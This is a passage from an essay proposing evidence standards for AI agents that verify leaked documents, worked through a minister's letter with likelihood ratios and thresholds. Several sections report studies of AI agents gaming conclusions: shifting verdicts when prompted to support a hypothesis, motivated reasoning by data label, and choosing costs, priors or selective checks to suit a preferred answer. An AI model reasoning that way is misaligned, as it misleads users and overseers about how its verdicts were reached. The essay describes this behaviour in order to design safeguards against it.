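### Letters for sources, numbers for content

The second step comes from the Admiralty code, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War and NATO still uses. An officer gives each report a letter for the source's track record and a number for how likely the information is to be true, given everything else known. "B2" means the source is usually reliable and the information is probably true.

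Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, asked 37 US Army captains how likely a report was to be true if they knew only its letter or only its number. The table shows their average answers.

| Source | Average | Information | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 86% | 1: confirmed by other sources | 93% |
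| B: usually reliable | 73% | 2: probably true | 79% |
| C: fairly reliable | 57% | 3: possibly true | 61% |
| D: not usually reliable | 36% | 4: doubtfully true | 38% |
| E: unreliable | 18% | 5: improbable | 21% |
| F: cannot be judged | – | 6: cannot be judged | – |

Individual captains disagreed widely. One took "probably true" to mean 53%, and another took it to mean 90%. F and 6 have no percentages because they mean "unknown", which is different from a bad grade, so an anonymous upload starts at F6.

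The Army's manual told officers to judge the source and the information independently, but only 10 of the 37 captains treated the two scales as independent. In an earlier field exercise that Samet describes, 87% of the ratings were matching pairs such as A1, B2 or C3, and 74% were B2, so the ratings did little to distinguish one report from another. In a follow-up, officers on an intelligence course differed from the official answer 15% of the time on the source and 49% of the time on the information. A flow chart of simple questions didn't help.

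Good sources tend to provide true information, so some matching between the letter and the number is reasonable. But an agent may derive the number from the letter and then give weight to both, which counts the source twice.

The wording of the question matters too. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments*, tested 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts. The analysts thought an E1 report (unreliable source, but confirmed elsewhere) was more likely to be accurate than an A5 report (reliable source, but improbable), yet they rated the A5 report as more trustworthy. A developer should therefore ask an agent how likely the information is to be accurate, because asking how trustworthy it is draws attention back to the source.

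Samet suggested replacing both scales with one probability based on everything known, including the source's record. This proposal keeps the grades as a short record of the agent's reasons and uses likelihood ratios for the arithmetic. The agent should grade only a source it has checked. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reports that models change how much weight they give a message based on its claimed source, even when nothing authenticates the claim. A PDF with the treasury's letterhead stays at F until someone shows that it came from the treasury.

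### One origin, one count

The code's best number, 1 ("confirmed by other sources"), is vulnerable to circular reporting. Samet asked what an officer should do when a few sources confirm each other by repeating the same improbable story. Under this standard, an agent can't give a 1 until it has traced the reports to separate origins.

An agent that looks only for news agency credits will miss other kinds of shared copy. Metales and colleagues labelled 150 pairs of near-identical articles from different outlets. Of these, 52 came from agency copy, 40 from newspapers with the same owner, 22 from syndication and 8 from press releases. Most of the rest were false matches caused by shared text such as login pages.

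They also tested the remedy of showing a model only one report from each chain of copies, using claims inserted into 15,084 real articles. The small model phi4 had accepted 57% to 67% of the false claims. With the remedy, it accepted 9% when the reports were plain copies, 14% when a model had reworded them and 34% when the rewrites included invented details. Its acceptance of true claims also fell by 2.4 points, and that of Llama 3.2, another small model, fell by 10 points. To catch rewrites, the method checks how many of the names in a report are missing from an earlier, similar one. This worked very well on machine rewrites but recognised only 17% of the articles that journalists had derived from a shared source. The method can't detect outlets that agree on a false story without copying each other.

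Counting each source once also makes estimates less accurate when the reports are independent. In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, telling two strong models to do this with independent reports typically moved their estimates about 20 percentage points away from the correct probability.

Medicine has a better rule in the Cochrane Handbook, a guide to reviewing clinical research, which tells reviewers to link all the reports of one study but keep the useful information from each. Models don't reliably do this on their own. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that they gave too much weight to several papers from the same trial, even when they could recognise the connection in a separate task. A program should therefore count the evidence, and give a later report its own likelihood ratio only for information that wasn't in the original source.

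### The bars and the words

The bars below come from the cost formula, assuming that a false assertion is 4, 9, 9 and 19 times as bad, respectively, as withholding a true one. These multiples are judgements, and developers who adopt the table should publish their own multiples.

| Type of claim | Required evidence | Bar | Permitted wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report exists | The page itself or an archived copy | 0.8 | "The newspaper reported that..." |
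| A document is authentic | A check that a forgery would probably have failed, by someone independent of whoever supplied the document | 0.9 | "The minister very likely wrote the letter", with the probability |
| Its contents are true | Evidence from outside the document, from someone in a position to know | 0.9 | "The minister very likely ordered the payment", with the probability and the evidence |
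| A named person did wrong | Two independent origins or an official finding, evidence of the rule broken as well as the act, and a search for the person's reply | 0.95 | "The national auditor found that the minister broke the payment rules", with the reply |

A claim has to meet both the evidence requirement and the bar. The evidence requirement stops an agent from accusing someone because of a statistic about other people, as in the rodeo case. If a claim fails either one, the agent calls it "refuted" when its probability is below 0.1 and otherwise leaves it unresolved. If the failed claim is an accusation of wrongdoing, the agent should leave it out of its report unless an identifiable person or body has made the accusation publicly.

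### The minister's letter

The first claim that needs a calculation is that the minister wrote the letter. The ratio of 7.1 for the examiner's "probably" comes from the large handwriting test, and the other inputs are illustrative.

Suppose that 30% of similar letters are genuine, which gives odds of 3 to 7.

| Evidence counted | Calculation | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 3 ÷ 7 | 0.43 | 30% |
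| The examiner | 0.43 × 7.1 | 3.04 | 75% |
| The examiner and the newspaper | 3.04 × 3 | 9.1 | 90% |
| The examiner and the treasury's files | 3.04 × 5 | 15.2 | 94% |

The third row mistakenly gives the newspaper a ratio of 3, as if its reporters had investigated the handwriting themselves, and so the letter just clears the bar of 0.9. But the newspaper wrote "appears" because it had seen the examiner's opinion. Once the agent knows that, the newspaper's ratio is 1 and the probability returns to 75%. The letter grades would not have exposed the mistake, since the examiner and the newspaper could each have earned a B2.

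The agent then finds that the treasury, the letter's supposed recipient, has a copy on file. A copy is five times as likely to be there if the minister wrote the letter as if someone forged it, because a forger would have had to plant one. The probability rises to 94%, so the agent can say that the minister very likely wrote the letter, once it has checked that the leaked scan isn't a picture of the treasury's copy. If it is, the files may still show when the letter arrived, but they are not a second origin for it. Counting the newspaper as well would have raised the probability to 98%.

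The agent still has to allow for the chance that the letter's contents are false. In the earlier examples, a letter the minister wrote had a 0.6 chance of having gone out as an order. The treasury's copy makes that more likely, say 0.85, although the minister could have sent a draft for comment or withdrawn the order the next day. The probability that the minister wrote the letter and it was a real order is 0.94 × 0.85, or about 80%, so that claim stays unresolved. With authorship at 94%, the 0.85 would have to rise to 0.96 to meet the threshold.

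The agent might then write:

> The minister very likely wrote this letter (about 94%, assuming three in ten similar letters are genuine). A handwriting examiner thinks the minister probably wrote it, and the treasury has a copy. The newspaper relied on the same examiner. Whether the minister ordered the payment is unresolved. A payment record that cites the letter would make an order much more likely, and a note withdrawing the letter would make it much less likely.

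The agent should also say what would reverse its verdict on the handwriting. Any new evidence with a ratio below about 0.6 would bring the probability back under 90%. A travel record that puts the minister abroad that day might have a ratio of 0.2, which would lower the probability to 75%. A 20% chance that the same forger produced the examiner's comparison samples would cut the examiner's ratio to 3.2 and the final probability to 87%.

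### Other priors and better forgers

The prior of 30% is a guess, and the verdict depends heavily on it. The last column of the next table replaces the examiner's ratio of 7.1 with 2, which is plausible if the alternative is a skilled forger.

| Prior | Examiner alone (7.1) | Examiner (7.1) and files (5) | Examiner (2) and files (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27% | 65% | 34% |
| 10% | 44% | 80% | 53% |
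| 20% | 64% | 90% | 71% |
| 30% | 75% | 94% | 81% |
| 45% | 85% | 97% | 89% |
| 60% | 91% | 98% | 94% |

At a prior of 60%, the examiner's opinion is enough by itself. At 5%, the examiner's opinion and the treasury's files together still leave about a one-in-three chance that somebody else wrote the letter. With both pieces of evidence, the prior must be just over 20% for the probability to exceed 0.9, so two reasonable agents with different priors could agree about all the evidence and still disagree about the verdict.

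An agent can guard against this by choosing a range of priors in advance and asserting the claim only if the evidence meets the threshold at the lowest one. With a range of 10% to 45%, it would need a combined ratio of 81, compared with 21 at a prior of 30%. The examiner and the files supply 35.5, so the agent would need further evidence with a ratio of about 2.3. Many genuine letters would stay unresolved for longer, and people would argue about the bottom of the range instead of the prior.

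A skilled forger causes a different problem, because the ratio of 7.1 comes from ordinary handwriting. If the ratio for skilled forgeries is 2, the letter ends at 81% and no longer passes. If only half of all forgeries are skilled, the ratio is about 3.1 and the letter still fails, at 87%.

The agent could use the lower ratio whenever somebody had both a motive to forge the document and access to samples of the handwriting. It would then rely more on evidence that a forger can't fake by copying handwriting, such as who has held the original. But nearly every minister has enemies and has signed public documents, so a genuine letter from a minister would need more support than one from an unknown clerk, and leaks about powerful people would be the hardest to confirm.

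### Costs chosen to fit the answer

If the agent has only the examiner's opinion, the odds that the minister wrote the letter are about 3 to 1. The letter passes if the agent treats a false accusation as 2.9 times as bad as a missed truth, but fails if it uses 3.5. After the treasury's copy turns up, an agent that wants to protect the minister can still block the letter by choosing a multiple of 16. None of these numbers looks absurd, and a reader who sees only the final verdict can't tell that the agent picked one to suit its conclusion.

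An experiment on data analysis suggests that agents can fail in this way. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, had Claude Code and Codex each run twenty tests of whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. In 10% of its runs, Claude Code concluded that it does. When the prompt told it to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the figure rose to 90%, although its estimates stayed essentially the same. The agent had left out the rule for turning estimates into a conclusion. Simply giving the agents a researcher's anti-immigration views changed their methods but not their overall estimates or verdicts.

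The developer should therefore fix the bars before the agent sees any evidence and have a program compare the probability with the bar. The program should not print a verdict without that comparison. Fixed bars leave less room for exceptions, however. A warning that a company has poisoned a town's water accuses the company of wrongdoing, so the table sets a bar of 0.95, which is much too high if people are about to drink the water. The developer could add a class for urgent dangers, but then someone has to decide what counts as urgent. The agent can also get around a fixed bar by raising the ratio for the treasury's files from 5 to 8, so the program should record every ratio and the reason for it.

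### Checking only the unwelcome documents

An agent can apply every bar correctly and still favour one side by choosing which documents to check. Suppose it receives 100 letters accusing members of the government and 100 accusing the opposition, and 80 in each group are genuine. Checking either group further would expose 15 of its 20 forgeries but also wrongly reject 8 genuine letters. If the agent checks only the letters about the government, it accepts 77 of them, including 5 forgeries, and all 100 letters about the opposition, including 20 forgeries. Each rejection might look reasonable on its own, but the opposition faces four times as many false accusations.

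*Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026) found signs of similar behaviour. Four agents analysed made-up data in 1,800 runs, and only the labels changed. For example, the same 20,000 health records described exposure to a Covid vaccine, alcohol or an unnamed "exposure X", and the agents had to decide whether the exposure caused throat cancer. The data contained a real harmful effect, but some ways of analysing them hid it.

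In the medical task and similar tasks on election fraud and war, agents answered yes most often when the label matched what they already believed and least often when it conflicted. Some also searched more or chose a different analysis depending on the label, most clearly in the medical task. Giving the agents less freedom reduced the effect but did not remove it.

Some of this may be legitimate. A Bayesian should demand more evidence for a surprising claim, and alcohol is a more plausible cause of throat cancer than a vaccine is. But the user never sees the prior. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) warns that agents make selective analysis much easier to do and much harder to detect. An agent should write down its prior before it opens the evidence and not change it afterwards. The prior then counts against an unwelcome document once, in the calculation, and not again through extra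 checks.

The simplest remedy is to run the same checks on every document of a given type. In the example, the agent would then run 200 checks instead of 100 and wrongly reject 16 genuine letters instead of 8. To run fewer checks, it could follow draft Rule 901(c) and require a specific reason for suspicion before any extra check, but an agent that looks for a reason can usually find one. A developer could also run a sample of cases twice with the parties' names swapped. This exposes bias well, but a changed verdict is not always a fault, because names can carry real information about how plausible an accusation is.

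### Passing every part of a doubtful claim

The first step of the standard creates an opening too. Take the claim that the minister corruptly paid a relative's company, and suppose the agent splits it like this:

| Part | Probability |
|---|---|
| The minister wrote the letter | 94% |
| The treasury acted on it | 95% |
| The company received the money | 96% |
| A relative owns the company | 92% |
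| The minister knew that | 91% |

Every part has a probability above 0.9, but if the parts are independent, the probability that all five are true is only 72%. If they aren't independent, it could be anywhere from 68%, which is 100% minus the combined doubts about each part (6 + 5 + 4 + 8 + 9 = 32 points), to 91%, the probability of the least likely part. Splitting the claim also dropped the word "corruptly". None of the five parts includes the claim that the minister paid the company *because* a relative owned it, and without that, the payment might have been an ordinary contract.

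Researchers have no general way to prevent this. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it covered that guarantees splitting a claim will preserve its truth. It also notes that a logically sound claim can still mislead, because readers infer more than the words establish. Formal methods do better with arithmetic. One system that checks financial claims against company filings accepted none of 600 false claims, while competing systems accepted between 6 and 92.

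Leaving claims whole can also cause errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found in an error analysis that a system often labeled compound claims as supported when the evidence covered only part of them. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that splitting a claim helps only when each part has its own matching evidence and a reliable label, and can otherwise make verification worse.

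Two systems try to keep the connection between the parts of a claim. *TRUST Agents* (2026) has a model write a logical formula that joins the parts and list any causal links between them. If the model can't produce a valid split, the system checks the whole claim. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) splits evidence into answers to who, what, when, where, why and how, then scores each passage again against the full claim. In the minister example, either method should show that nothing in the evidence explains why the company got the money. Both still depend on a model reading the claim correctly.

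The arithmetic is easier to fix. The agent can add up its doubts about the parts and accept the whole claim only if the total is below 10 percentage points, or below 5 for an accusation of wrongdoing. This guarantees that the whole claim meets its threshold, however the parts depend on one another. The rule is strict for long claims, since the agent's confidence in five parts would have to average more than 98% to meet even the lower threshold. When one good record establishes several parts at once, the agent should treat them as a single part, because counting them separately would be needlessly strict.

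### What defenders of each view would still reject

Someone who wants one strict bar would object to saying, on these figures, that the minister "very likely" wrote the letter. If the probability really is 94%, someone else wrote about one in sixteen such letters. Worse, the letter reached "very likely" because of the ratio of 5 for the treasury's files, which is illustrative and which nobody has measured. A strict verifier would say only that an examiner thinks the minister probably wrote the letter and that the treasury has a copy. It would leave the authorship unresolved until the files contained something closer to proof.

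Defenders of a bar based on the consequences of error would accept the calculation but dislike the rigid table. The table gives every accusation of wrongdoing a bar of 0.95, whether it concerns a parking fine or a murder, and whether the agent is labelling a post it can correct in an hour or writing a report that people will print. Some would also reject the required types of evidence. If a single source makes an accusation 97% likely, they would see no reason to withhold it for lack of a second source. Kaplow's followers would add that the table doesn't account for how forgers will respond once they have read it.

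People who would leave the verdict to the reader could accept most of the steps, especially tracing origins and naming what would change the answer. They would reject the prior, because the agent chose 30% and the table of priors shows that this choice affected the verdict as much as the examiner did. An agent that supplies the prior, weighs the evidence and announces the result acts as both witness and judge, and few readers will look past "very likely" to the assumption in brackets. They would print the two ratios and the table of priors without a verdict.
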